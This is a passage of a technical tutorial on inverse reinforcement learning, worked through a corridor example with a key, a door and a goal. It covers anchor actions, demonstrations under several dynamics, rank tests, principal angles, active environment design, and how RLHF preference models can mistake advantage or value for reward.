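Suppose the long way round is blocked, so the key route is the only way to G. The goal gives a reward of 5.56 per step, which corresponds to 50 for entering it, and each move carries an effort penalty of 4.5 for the demonstrator. A state-only reward of 0 for A, −0.5 for K, −1 for D and 4.06 for G can still fit the demonstrator's choices perfectly. An observer would conclude that the demonstrator dislikes holding the key. Because the reward cannot penalize movement, an agent trained on it would walk any distance between two states with the same reward.

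When the environment offers more choices, the observer can sometimes detect the mistake. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a soft-optimal policy only if some function v satisfies

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = γ(E[v(s')] after a − E[v(s')] after b)

for every state and every pair of actions a and b. With both routes open, this gives a simple test. At each state along a route, take the log-odds of moving on rather than waiting, and add them up from A to G. Under a state-only reward, both totals must equal γ(v(G) − v(A)). Without effort, the totals are both 13.5. If each move costs 4.5, the total for the long way is 4.5 lower than for the key route, because it takes one more move. No state-only reward can explain that difference. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions as small as the data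 allow.

Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict and let the reward depend on the action. Their method combines discriminators from different stages of training, and it encodes the state and action before passing them to the discriminator. The encoding is trained so that another network cannot predict the next state from it, which should stop the discriminator from rewarding an action for where it leads. They report higher returns than earlier adversarial methods in four simulated tasks with changed dynamics. However, the encoding could remove too much information. At D, entering G and waiting differ only in where the agent goes next, so an encoding with no information about the next state could not distinguish reaching the goal from standing still.

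### Fix the payoff of one action

Econometricians usually let the reward depend on the action and fix the payoff of one action, called the anchor action, in every state before looking at the data. Kang explains that in a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is "replace the engine", whose payoff comes from the cost of a new engine.

If the anchor pays 0, the formula for all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator becomes an equation for v:

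v(s) = γE[v(s')] − log π(anchor|s)

where the average is over the states that may follow the anchor action. Like the Bellman equation, it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once v is known, the same formula gives the reward of every other action.

In the corridor, waiting is a convenient anchor because it leaves the agent where it is. The next state is then s itself, so the equation simplifies to

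v(s) = −log π(wait|s) / (1 − γ)

With the episode ending at G again and a reward of 50 for entering it, the soft-optimal demonstrator gives these numbers:

| State | Probability of waiting | −log of the probability | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.73% | 4.055 | 40.55 |
| K | 1.11% | 4.502 | 45.02 |
| D | 0.67% | 5.001 | 50.01 |

The reward for fetching the key is log π(fetch|A) + v(A) − 0.9 × v(K) = −0.035 + 40.55 − 40.52, which is zero apart from rounding. The anchor has removed all the leaked value without requiring deterministic outcomes, linked states or a reward that depends only on the state.

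The method depends on accurate estimates of how often the demonstrator takes the anchor action. In 1,000 visits to D, we would expect about seven waits. If the observer sees ten, the estimate of v(D) is about 46 instead of 50, and the recovered reward for opening the door is 3.6 instead of zero. If the observer sees no waits, the formula has no finite answer.

A mistake about the anchor's payoff causes similar errors. Suppose the reward for entering G is again 1, as in the original example, but the demonstrator enjoys standing at K, so waiting there has a true reward of 0.01. An observer who sets this reward to 0 underestimates v(K) by 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The recovered reward is then 0.1 too low for opening the door and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 too high for fetching the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, v(K) would be too low by 1.

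The extra 0.09 exceeds the 0.0729 that keeps an agent reaching into the emptied cupboard forever. An error of 0.01 in the reward for waiting could therefore keep the agent from ever reaching the goal.

If the same error applies in every state before G, most of it cancels in the rewards for steps between those states, and each is only 0.01 too low. The reward for entering G is 0.1 too low, because v(G) is fixed at zero and has no error to offset the one in v(D).

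If the anchor action ends the episode, errors in its payoff are not multiplied. Nothing follows the action, so v(s) is its payoff minus log π(anchor|s), and an error of 0.01 in the payoff causes an error of 0.01 in v(s). Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues used such an anchor with AIRL to analyse how people read serialised fiction. Readers could stop at any time, and the researchers set the payoff of stopping to zero. This let them separate readers' enjoyment of a chapter from their wish to find out what happens next, and predict how readers would respond if some chapters were free.

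### Which predictions survive a wrong anchor

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can explain. For the same reason, the demonstrations can never show that the anchor is wrong. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions about new situations. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that a wrong anchor can distort other estimates. Data on payoffs or values would make the assumption unnecessary, but researchers rarely have such data.

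Some predictions are correct even when the anchor is wrong. A wrong anchor adds a shaping term to the reward, and the prediction is right after any change that leaves this term a shaping term. For example, if someone introduces a fee of 0.05 for opening the corridor's door, subtracting 0.05 from the recovered reward for that action gives the true new reward plus the same shaping term, so the predicted behaviour is correct.

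Percentage changes to the reward, however, can lead to wrong predictions. If a policy doubles the demonstrator's reward for fetching the key, the true reward stays at 0 but the recovered reward rises from 0.09 to 0.18, leading to the wrong prediction that the demonstrator will fetch the key more often. Predictions about new dynamics are also unreliable, unless the stored term happens to be a shaping term under those dynamics too.

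Economists have worked out these conditions in detail. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) credits Aguirregabiria and Suzuki with studying the problem in 2014, and Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues with extending the analysis in 2021 to nearly every kind of prediction economists make with single-agent models. When several agents respond to one another, even a fixed fee can lead to wrong predictions. Each agent's behaviour is part of the environment the others face, so a fee that changes what one agent does also changes the dynamics for the others.

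Estimates of welfare need separate care. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) finds that in standard models of consumer demand, market shares do not depend on the normalisation, but levels of welfare and percentage changes in it generally do. Consumers in those models do not plan for the future, but the same problem arises in the corridor. The wrong anchor understates the agent's welfare at K by 0.1 both before and after the new door fee, so the estimated loss from the fee is correct but the percentage loss is not.

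### Sparse rewards, chosen features and averages

Another common assumption is that the demonstrator cares about only a few things. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 that Ng and Russell's early method makes this assumption implicitly. The method returns the reward that an observer would find most probable if they expected most rewards to be zero or close to it.

For a soft-optimal demonstrator in the corridor, choosing the reward with the fewest nonzero numbers recovers the true reward, which has two, one for each way into G. Every other reward that fits has more. But finding the smallest count is hard in large problems, so methods usually penalise the sum of the absolute values instead. With a reward of 50 for entering G, that sum is 100 for the true reward but only about 31 for the soft advantage, which fits equally well. The penalty therefore favours a reward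 full of future value, as feature matching did when every action had its own weight.

If the demonstrator is fully optimal, allowing only one nonzero reward does not exclude instrumental value. A reward of 1 for fetching the key and 0 for everything else makes the demonstrated route optimal, since nothing the agent does afterwards matters. The 1 is entirely instrumental value. A penalty on the size of rewards can even favour this solution. At A, a reward of 0.81 for the key is worth as much as a reward of 1 at the goal, and the smaller reward incurs a smaller penalty.

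Choosing the features by hand is a more direct way to exclude leaked value, and it worked when "enters G" was the only feature. If the observer adds the features "fetches the key" and "opens the door" but none for waiting, every reward the features can express gives 0 for waiting. Waiting then acts as an anchor, and the two new weights come out as zero. If the observer also adds a feature for waiting in each state, the features can represent shaping, and the ambiguity returns. You can check a feature list before collecting any data by testing whether a weighted sum of the features can equal γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some nonconstant Φ.

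A feature list that omits what the demonstrator wants causes the opposite problem. If "fetches the key" is the only feature, the method has to give it a positive weight, because the demonstrator fetches the key far more often than an agent with no preferences would. Rawat and Rust cite an argument by Ziebart and colleagues that features inevitably miss some of what the demonstrator cares about. An observer should therefore be suspicious of a large weight on something that usually comes just before an outcome missing from the list.

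An observer with no basis for choosing among the rewards that fit might average them. The set of such rewards is unbounded, so the observer first has to choose a range for each v(s). If every range runs from −10 to 10 and is weighted uniformly, the average v is zero in every state and the average reward is log π(a|s), the soft advantage. The average contains no leaked value only if the ranges are centred on the true value function, up to a constant. But an observer who knew that function could calculate the reward directly.

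## Collect demonstrations under more than one dynamics or discount

Demonstrations from a second environment can provide evidence to fix the free numbers v(s), rather than fixing them by assuming a restricted form for the reward, provided the demonstrator wants the same things in both environments. Suppose the cupboard that held the corridor's key is now empty, so "fetch the key" leaves the agent at A. If a demonstrator who knows this walks round to G, that suggests reaching into the cupboard was never worth much in itself.

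With a soft-optimal demonstrator, we can measure the reward for fetching relative to waiting. Fetching, which means reaching into the cupboard, now leaves the agent at A, as waiting does. The future value is therefore the same after either action, and their Q-values differ only by their rewards. This difference in reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities. With a reward of 50 for entering G, the demonstrator walks round on about 95 percent of its decisions at A, and fetches or waits on about 2.6 percent each. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so fetching gives no more reward than waiting. Under the shaped reward, which gives 22.5 for fetching on this scale, the demonstrator would fetch about six billion times for every time it waited.

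### A false reward has to fit both environments

As Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note, only shaping leaves a soft-optimal agent's behaviour unchanged. A false reward that fits the demonstrations in two environments must therefore be a shaped version of the true reward in each, with a potential Φ1 in one and Φ2 in the other. The false reward is the same list of numbers both times, so the two shaping terms must be equal:

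Φ1(s) − γE1[Φ1(s')] = Φ2(s) − γE2[Φ2(s')]

for every state and action, where E1 and E2 average over the next states in the two environments. Equal constants always solve these equations, and they only shift every reward by the same amount. If nothing else solves them, the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

In the corridor, waiting leads from s back to s in both environments. Its equation is (1 − γ)Φ1(s) = (1 − γ)Φ2(s), so the two potentials agree everywhere and we can call both Φ. Fetching leads to K when the cupboard is full and to A when it is empty, which gives

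Φ(A) − γΦ(K) = Φ(A) − γΦ(A)

so K must have the same potential as A. This rules out any payment for fetching beyond the payment for waiting. But every other action works as before, so the potential of D is still free. The observer could still recover a reward that pays 0.45 for opening the door and takes the money back at the goal.

A fully optimal demonstrator gives weaker evidence. If the goal is worth 1 and the rest of the reward function is correct, walking round shows only that the reward for fetching is at most 0.0729, because a larger one would make staying at the cupboard the better choice. If the demonstrator still walked round when that route was ten steps longer, the limit would fall to about 0.025.

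### Two dynamics or two discount factors

Cao and colleagues prove the general result for soft-optimal demonstrators. The two environments may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both, and each side of the equation uses its own discount. If the equations force at least one of the potentials to be constant, then either the two sets of demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant or no reward fits both. In the second case, the observer learns that an assumption has failed, perhaps the assumption that both demonstrators want the same thing.

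Demonstrations at a second discount factor help because shaping that cancels at one discount generally does not cancel at another. At a discount of 0.9, the corridor's true reward and its shaped version both predict that the demonstrator waits on 0.67 percent of its steps at D. At 0.95, the true reward predicts 8.2 percent and the shaped one 2.3 percent.

This only works if the observer knows both discount factors and assumes that a patient person and an impatient one share the same reward. That assumption may be harder to defend than assuming that one person's reward stays the same when a door is locked.

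### The rank test

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check as stated. Rolland and colleagues turned it into an equivalent test that needs only the dynamics and the discount factors, so you can run it before collecting any demonstrations:

1. For each environment and action, write the transition matrix. It has a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and its entries are probabilities.
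2. Multiply the matrix by that environment's discount factor and subtract the result from the identity matrix.
3. For each action, put the two environments' matrices side by side. Then stack these pairs on top of each other, leaving out rows for actions that a state doesn't offer.
4. Compute the rank of the stack, which is the number of its columns that are independent of one another. With n states there are 2n columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1.

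To apply this to the corridor, we let the agent stay at G and collect the reward there on every step, so that an action's immediate reward doesn't depend on whether the action succeeds. The corridor then has seven states, so the rank has to be 13. The original corridor has a discount of 0.9.

| Second environment | Rank | Free numbers left, besides the constant |
|---|---|---|
| The same corridor again | 7 | 6 |
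| Cupboard empty | 8 | 5 |
| Cupboard empty and door welded shut | 9 | 4 |
| Every move fails one time in ten | 13 | 0 |
| Discount of 0.95 | 13 | 0 |

Emptying the cupboard changes one action and forces only two states to have the same potential, but a slippery floor changes every move. If moving from s to s' fails one time in ten, leaving the agent in s, then Φ(s') must equal 0.1Φ(s) + 0.9Φ(s'). Neighbouring states must therefore have the same potential, so all seven states do.

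With three environments, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3n − 1. Rolland and colleagues ran the two-environment test on 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. A 100-cell grid also passed the test when the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other.

If the two environments differ only in their discount, the test reduces to the condition under which a state-only reward is identifiable from one demonstrator, though here the true reward may depend on the action. The coin-toss problem still fails the test, since no action in it can make y more likely than z at any discount.

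Some ambiguities remain no matter how many environments the demonstrations cover. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one the agent can't influence, such as the weather. A demonstrator may enjoy sunny days but can't bring them about, so the enjoyment never affects a choice. Failing to recover this preference also doesn't affect predictions as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control. In their grid with random wind, the reward was never identifiable, but after four demonstrators facing different winds, a fifth added no further information about it. The recovered reward then produced the right policy under a new wind distribution.

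That result illustrates a weaker requirement, which is enough to predict behaviour in one particular new environment. Every reward that fits the observed environments gives the right behaviour in the new one if and only if demonstrations there would not rule out any of those rewards. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for this condition too.

### How different the environments have to be

A rank test is pass or fail, so it doesn't measure how well a finite set of demonstrations can distinguish the true reward from others. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the demonstrator wants to be in state 1. In one environment, the actions have no effect. In the other, one action in state 0 changes the chance of staying there by a small amount β.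 The pair of environments passes the rank test for every β above zero. But when β is small, the demonstrator acts almost at random in both, so the opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrations nearly as well. An agent trained on that opposite reward does badly once its actions have a large effect on the state.

The slippery corridor has the same weakness. If moves fail with probability p, calculating the difference in value between two neighbouring states requires dividing by 0.9p. This multiplies any error in a move's estimated log-probability by about 2 if moves fail half the time, and by about 111 if they fail one time in a hundred.

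When the dynamics are estimated, small errors can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. The true pair of environments passes the rank test if this value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition matrix.

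Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no answer of the rank test with principal angles. A reward can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. All the shaping terms for one dynamics then form a flat surface through the origin, like a line or a plane but usually with more dimensions, and a second dynamics gives another. Principal angles describe how the two surfaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other, and it is always zero because both surfaces contain the constant rewards. The second is the smallest angle that remains after setting the constants aside. If it is also zero, the surfaces share another direction and the rank test fails.

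With finite data, each environment confines the recovered reward to a strip around its own surface. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region, while two that are nearly parallel overlap along a great length. The resulting bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to

ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

where θ₂ is the second principal angle and ε̂ is the most that either demonstrator appears to lose when judged by the recovered reward. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large.

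With demonstrations from only one environment, the bound depends instead on the largest principal angle between the old dynamics and the new. The reward transfers well if this angle is small, and the angle is small when the dynamics change only slightly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-environment result on a windy grid, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and the other an east wind. When the winds were stronger, the second angle was larger, and the recovered reward was closer to the true reward and worked better both under a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions relabelled. The angles are more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting losses, because one factor in the bound can be very large. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards no larger than the entropy weight, that factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

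### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while moving an obstacle may take little effort. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the observer choose the environment for the next demonstration. They describe a maze with three goals, in which the demonstrator always goes to the nearest one. More demonstrations in that maze would not reveal the other two goals to the observer.

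Their method keeps a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the data so far. For each candidate maze, it finds the policy that does best on average over those rewards and calculates how much that policy is expected to lose compared with the best policy for the true reward. The demonstrator then acts in the maze where this loss is largest. The method doesn't collect demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about places that no good policy would visit.

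Demonstrations from a poorly chosen environment can be redundant. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that for some pairs of environments, every reward that fits all optimal demonstrations in the first also fits those in the second, but not the reverse. Once there are enough demonstrations from the first environment, demonstrations from the second add no information about the reward.

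When the environment contains another agent, changing that agent's behaviour has the same effect as changing the dynamics. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers planning patrols and poachers reacting to them. They prove that in some games, responses to a single fixed strategy never reveal enough about the follower's reward for the leader to choose well, even with unlimited data. In their method, the leader varies its strategy to get informative responses, and its loss shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions.

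Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a selection rule for changing dynamics that comes with a guarantee. They measure the information a set of dynamics provides about a given change to the reward by how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour would respond to it. Shaping gets a score of zero, because the behaviour does not respond at all. The information gain of a candidate is

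the largest value, over all changes to the reward, of (information from the candidate) / (information collected so far)

counting only changes that at least one of the available dynamics can reveal. The rule picks the candidate with the largest gain. The same number also limits the loss from using the current reward in that environment, so the rule sends the demonstrator where the reward has the weakest guarantee.

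The calculation depends on the demonstrator's true reward, which the observer has to replace with an estimate. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, taking the available dynamics in turn until the estimate is reliable. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss over the available dynamics is at most about

d* × d / (n × m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions in the reward that the available dynamics can reveal together, and d* is a similar count that allows for noise. Taking the dynamics in turn throughout has a guarantee with the number of available dynamics in place of d. For dynamics outside the set, the bound has an extra term for the parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, but a better set of environments can.

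### Random problems and mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the rule on random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics, using principal angles to control how much the dynamics differed. When all ten gave the same information about the reward, choosing among them made no difference. When they all differed by about the same amount, the rule chose them nearly in turn. It helped most when some dynamics differed more than others. In those sets, it mostly chose dynamics whose rewards transferred well to the rest, along with the one least like the others.

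After 100 demonstrations, they used each method in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss, here multiplied by 100:

| Method | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned under one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
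| Policy copied under one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In both columns, the reward learned under one dynamics did worse than a copied policy. Learning a reward beat copying a policy only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

The second test used 100 mazes on a grid of 49 cells, with a reward for waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, actively choosing mazes reached the same worst-case loss with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. With a warm-up, active choice caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The proof requires the warm-up, but the warm-up made the results worse in every maze setting tested.

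The guarantee doesn't explain this advantage, because it favours active choice only when there are more available dynamics than reward directions to learn. Here there were only 100 mazes, and one open maze with five actions in each of its 49 cells can reveal nearly 200 directions.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal, and the active rule often chose them. With no goal to reach, a soft-optimal demonstrator in an open maze picks its actions at random. If an ordinary cell had its own reward, the demonstrator would drift towards it, so random wandering shows that the cells it can reach are all worth the same. The wandering also covers cells that a demonstrator heading straight for a goal would rarely visit. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid such mazes because a wrong reward does almost no harm where no policy can achieve anything.

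We can make the corridor unsolvable by walling off G. Stepping towards G from D now leaves the agent at D, just as waiting does, so the demonstrator chooses the two equally often. The shaped reward with equal potentials at K and D deducts 25 for that step, so an agent following it would almost never try the step. Demonstrations with the wall therefore show that this reward is wrong. They would not rule out a reward that gives reward for getting the key and takes it back at the door. Testing a suspected means requires changing what it leads to, and with the wall at G, fetching the key and opening the door still work as before.

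### Demonstrators who have to adapt

All of these tests used small problems in which the researchers could list every state and compute the optimal policy exactly. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption ruled out no rewards in their tests, because every state and action had its own weight. A larger problem would need a shorter list of features, which might leave out something the demonstrator wants. Their method also has to solve each available environment again whenever it updates the reward.

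It also works best to choose environments one at a time. Villin and colleagues tried a version that chooses them all before the first demonstration. It was competitive on the random problems but did worse on the mazes than rotating through the environments, so rotation is a reasonable default if you have to choose all the environments in advance.

The observer also needs to know how random the demonstrator's choices are. A wrong guess adds an error that grows with the square of the relative mistake, and more demonstrations do not remove it. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to demonstrators who are slightly wrong about the task, but only if a single nearby reward explains the demonstrators' behavior in every environment.

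A demonstrator who has not noticed a change fails that condition, and the mistaken belief distorts the recovered reward, as it did with the welded door. If nobody tells the corridor's demonstrator that the cupboard is empty, it keeps reaching in at first, and the observer concludes that reaching in is worth 4 more than waiting. The recovered reward then includes the kind of instrumental value that the second environment was meant to exclude. Habit would have the same effect. The observer should therefore tell the demonstrator about each change, or leave out the first attempts after it, and check that the behaviour has settled before using it.

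## Handle comparisons and ratings that already contain expected outcomes

People who can't demonstrate a task can often still tell good behaviour from bad. Many methods therefore show a person two short clips of an agent, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. Christiano and colleagues popularised this approach in 2017, and developers now use it to train language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instrumental value can still end up in the reward, even though the person doesn't have to plan or act. Someone who watches the corridor's agent fetch the key may like the clip only because the key leads to the goal. A method that counts everything people like as reward will then assign a reward to the key.

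### Three ways to score a clip

A model of these choices gives each clip a score and assumes that the person picks the first clip with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score of the second − score of the first))

Researchers disagree about what the score is. Three candidates are:

- **Partial return** is the discounted sum of the rewards within the clip. Most RLHF methods assume it.
- **Regret** is the value lost through poor decisions in the clip, which equals minus the discounted sum of the advantages. A lower regret is better, so the score is minus the regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed this model.
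- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus the discounted value of the clip's last state, as the person estimates it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed this model.

All three differ on even a single pair of clips from the corridor. In the first clip, the agent is at A and fetches the key. In the second, it is at D, one step from the goal, and waits.

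| Score | Fetch the key at A | Wait at D | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | neither |
| Minus the regret | 0 | −0.1 | fetch |
| Bootstrapped return | 0.81 | 0.9 | wait |

Neither clip contains a reward, so a person who judges by partial return is indifferent. A person who judges by regret prefers the first clip, where the agent made the right decision, and one who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the second, where the agent ends up closer to the goal. If all rewards were 50 times as large, these two people would pick their preferred clips 99.3 and 98.9 percent of the time, respectively.

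The table lists the reward, advantage and Q-value of each action. For one-step clips whose outcomes are certain, the three models of judgement correspond exactly to the three quantities that IRL methods return.

In longer clips the advantages telescope, as shaping terms do. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the person values states correctly, the negative of the regret equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the first state. The two models therefore predict the same preference between any two clips that start in the same state.

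Regret and the bootstrapped return differ again when outcomes are random. Suppose fetching the key succeeds half the time and is still the best action at A. A person who judges by regret rates a successful attempt and a failed one equally, because the decision was the same. But the bootstrapped return is 0.81 for the success and about 0.66 for the failure.

### Which model fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested partial return against regret with people recruited online. Participants learned to steer a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. Each move cost a small amount, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. The researchers taught participants these amounts, so the true reward was known. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons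 from 50 of the 143 participants.

They measured how well each model predicted people's choices by its average loss, where lower is better and random guessing gives 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62, and the regret model had a loss of 0.57. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, so they were evidently considering more than the rewards in the clip.

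The margin is modest, and both models are much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because no model can get a loss below 0.69 on a pair people judged equal. The study also used a single task in which the outcome of every move was certain, so it could not show whether people judge decisions or results when luck is involved.

The choice of model also affected the rewards learned from these answers. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models did well, but only after the researchers collected extra pairs chosen to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, the partial-return model's rewards produced driving worse than random. In an appendix, the regret model matched or beat a model based on the bootstrapped return with correct values, which adds the value of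 the last state to the partial return and ignores the value of the first.

Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret determine which policies are optimal, while comparisons made by partial return may not. For example, a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10 is better than a safe option worth 0 only if the win exceeds 10. A perfectly consistent person who judges by partial return ranks winning above the safe option and losing below it, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. A person who judges by regret ranks both outcomes above the safe option when the win is 11, and below it when the win is 9.

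Knowing the best policy isn't enough to determine what someone wants for its own sake. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so comparisons made by regret fit the corridor's shaped reward, which gives 0.45 for fetching the key, as well as they fit the true one. If people judged one-step clips by partial return, with the kind of randomness in the formula above, their answers would reveal the reward up to a constant. The regret model describes people better, but under it their answers provide less information about which things they want for their own sake and which they want as a means to something else.

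### Learning the advantage by mistake

Most RLHF methods assume that people judge clips by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what these methods learn if people actually judge by regret. The methods fit a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain people's choices. If people judge by regret, those numbers are the advantages, the same function that unrestricted AIRL returns.

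Exact advantages can serve as rewards in the original environment without changing the best policy. Knox and colleagues add that this holds at any discount factor, because the highest total reward available from any state is always 0.

A learned advantage is only an estimate, however, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine its constant offset, because adding the same constant to every step raises both clips' totals equally and changes no predicted choice. Suppose the estimate in the corridor is 0.15 too high everywhere. At D, waiting then scores 0.05 and entering the goal scores 0.15. An agent that treats these scores as rewards can collect 0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 by waiting forever, so it stays in the doorway. If it instead took the action with the highest score, it would still enter the goal.

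Knox and colleagues traced such failures to loops, sequences of steps that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, an agent that finds a loop with a positive total reward will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. They predicted that the best loop's total would determine whether planning with the learned function as a reward works better than taking the highest-scored action directly.

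The researchers tested this prediction in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, varying the number of comparisons, the length of the clips and whether the simulated judge made mistakes. The two ways of using the function performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went in the predicted direction. In the other two, both ways were close to optimal. The prediction came from a detailed analysis of the same 90 grids, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new problems would be. An engineer also can't use the result to predict which sign the loops will have, because the researchers had not worked out what determines it.

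They solve this by letting clips run past the end of the episode. After the agent reaches G, it stays there, and every further step counts as 0. This determines the constant. Suppose the agent enters the goal and stays there for a step in one clip, and fetches the key and opens the door in another. Both clips have zero regret, so the person is indifferent between them. An error of c per step would add c to the first clip and 2c to the second, so the two can be equal only if c is 0.

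In experiments on 30 random grids, including these extra steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues report that including the steps made a large difference to agents that used the scores as rewards, and no noticeable difference to agents that took the highest-scored action.

Subtracting the highest score in each state from every score in that state directly sets the maximum to 0. On the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two kinds of agent. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because if people actually judged by partial return, the subtraction could change which policy is best. Anyone confident that people judge by regret can skip planning and take the highest-scored action.

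Chatbot developers usually train a scoring model on comparisons of single replies, then train the chatbot to produce a high-scoring reply at each turn, without adding up scores over the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this is the right way to use an advantage but an odd way to use a reward, since it ignores everything after the current reply. If developers added up the same scores over many turns, scores that were all too high by the same amount would reward the chatbot for prolonging the conversation.

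### Ratings that praise good actions

The same difficulty arises when people rate behaviour as it happens. In a 2015 study by Ho, Littman and colleagues, as summarised by Marklund and colleagues, people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available, rather than its immediate reward. An agent that treated this feedback as reward could learn to remain in worthless states. Ho, Littman and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2019 paper, *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

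Adding up praise is riskier than adding up exact advantages, because an exact advantage is never positive. Suppose the corridor's agent can also put the key back, which returns it to A. A trainer gives 1 point for each correct step and takes away 0.5 for putting the key back. Completing the key route earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Fetching the key and putting it back forever earns (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.89, so an agent that maximises the trainer's points never reaches the goal.

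The trainer is right about which actions are good, because an agent that took the highest-rated action in each state would go straight to the goal. Ratings of this kind can be used as advice about actions, but if you need a reward for planning, you should first check whether any loop has a positive total. Here, a penalty of 1.5 for putting the key back would have prevented a positive total.

### One-step comparisons can return the value function

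Marklund and colleagues reach a more alarming result for people who judge by bootstrapped return. They consider a state-only reward and pairs of one-step clips that begin in the same state. The learner assumes that people judge by partial return, and it counts the reward of both states in each clip. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant.

The proof is short. Suppose one clip goes from s to x and the other from s to y. The person compares r(s) + V(x) with r(s) + V(y), and r(s) cancels. The learner explains the choice by comparing r̂(s) + r̂(x) with r̂(s) + r̂(y), where r̂ is the learned reward, and r̂(s) cancels too. The choice probabilities match only if

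r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, r̂ and V can differ only by a constant.

If the agent in the corridor stays at G and collects 0.111 per step, the true reward depends only on the state. The learned reward is then 0.81 at A, 0.9 at K, 1 at D and 1.11 at G, plus some constant. Discounting multiplies both sides of the equation by 0.9, which doesn't change the result. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the degree of conflation is 1. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

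Restricting the reward to the state helped when the method modelled the demonstrator's planning, but it makes the problem worse here. The partial-return model has no separate term for the future, so everything the person expects after the clip has to go into the reward of the clip's last state.

If the person's beliefs are correct and you know the dynamics and discount, you can remove the expected outcomes by subtracting the discounted value of the best next state. For K this gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and for G it gives 1.11 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 0.111. The unknown constant shifts all the results equally, which is harmless as long as the task never ends.

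### How harmful is the mistake?

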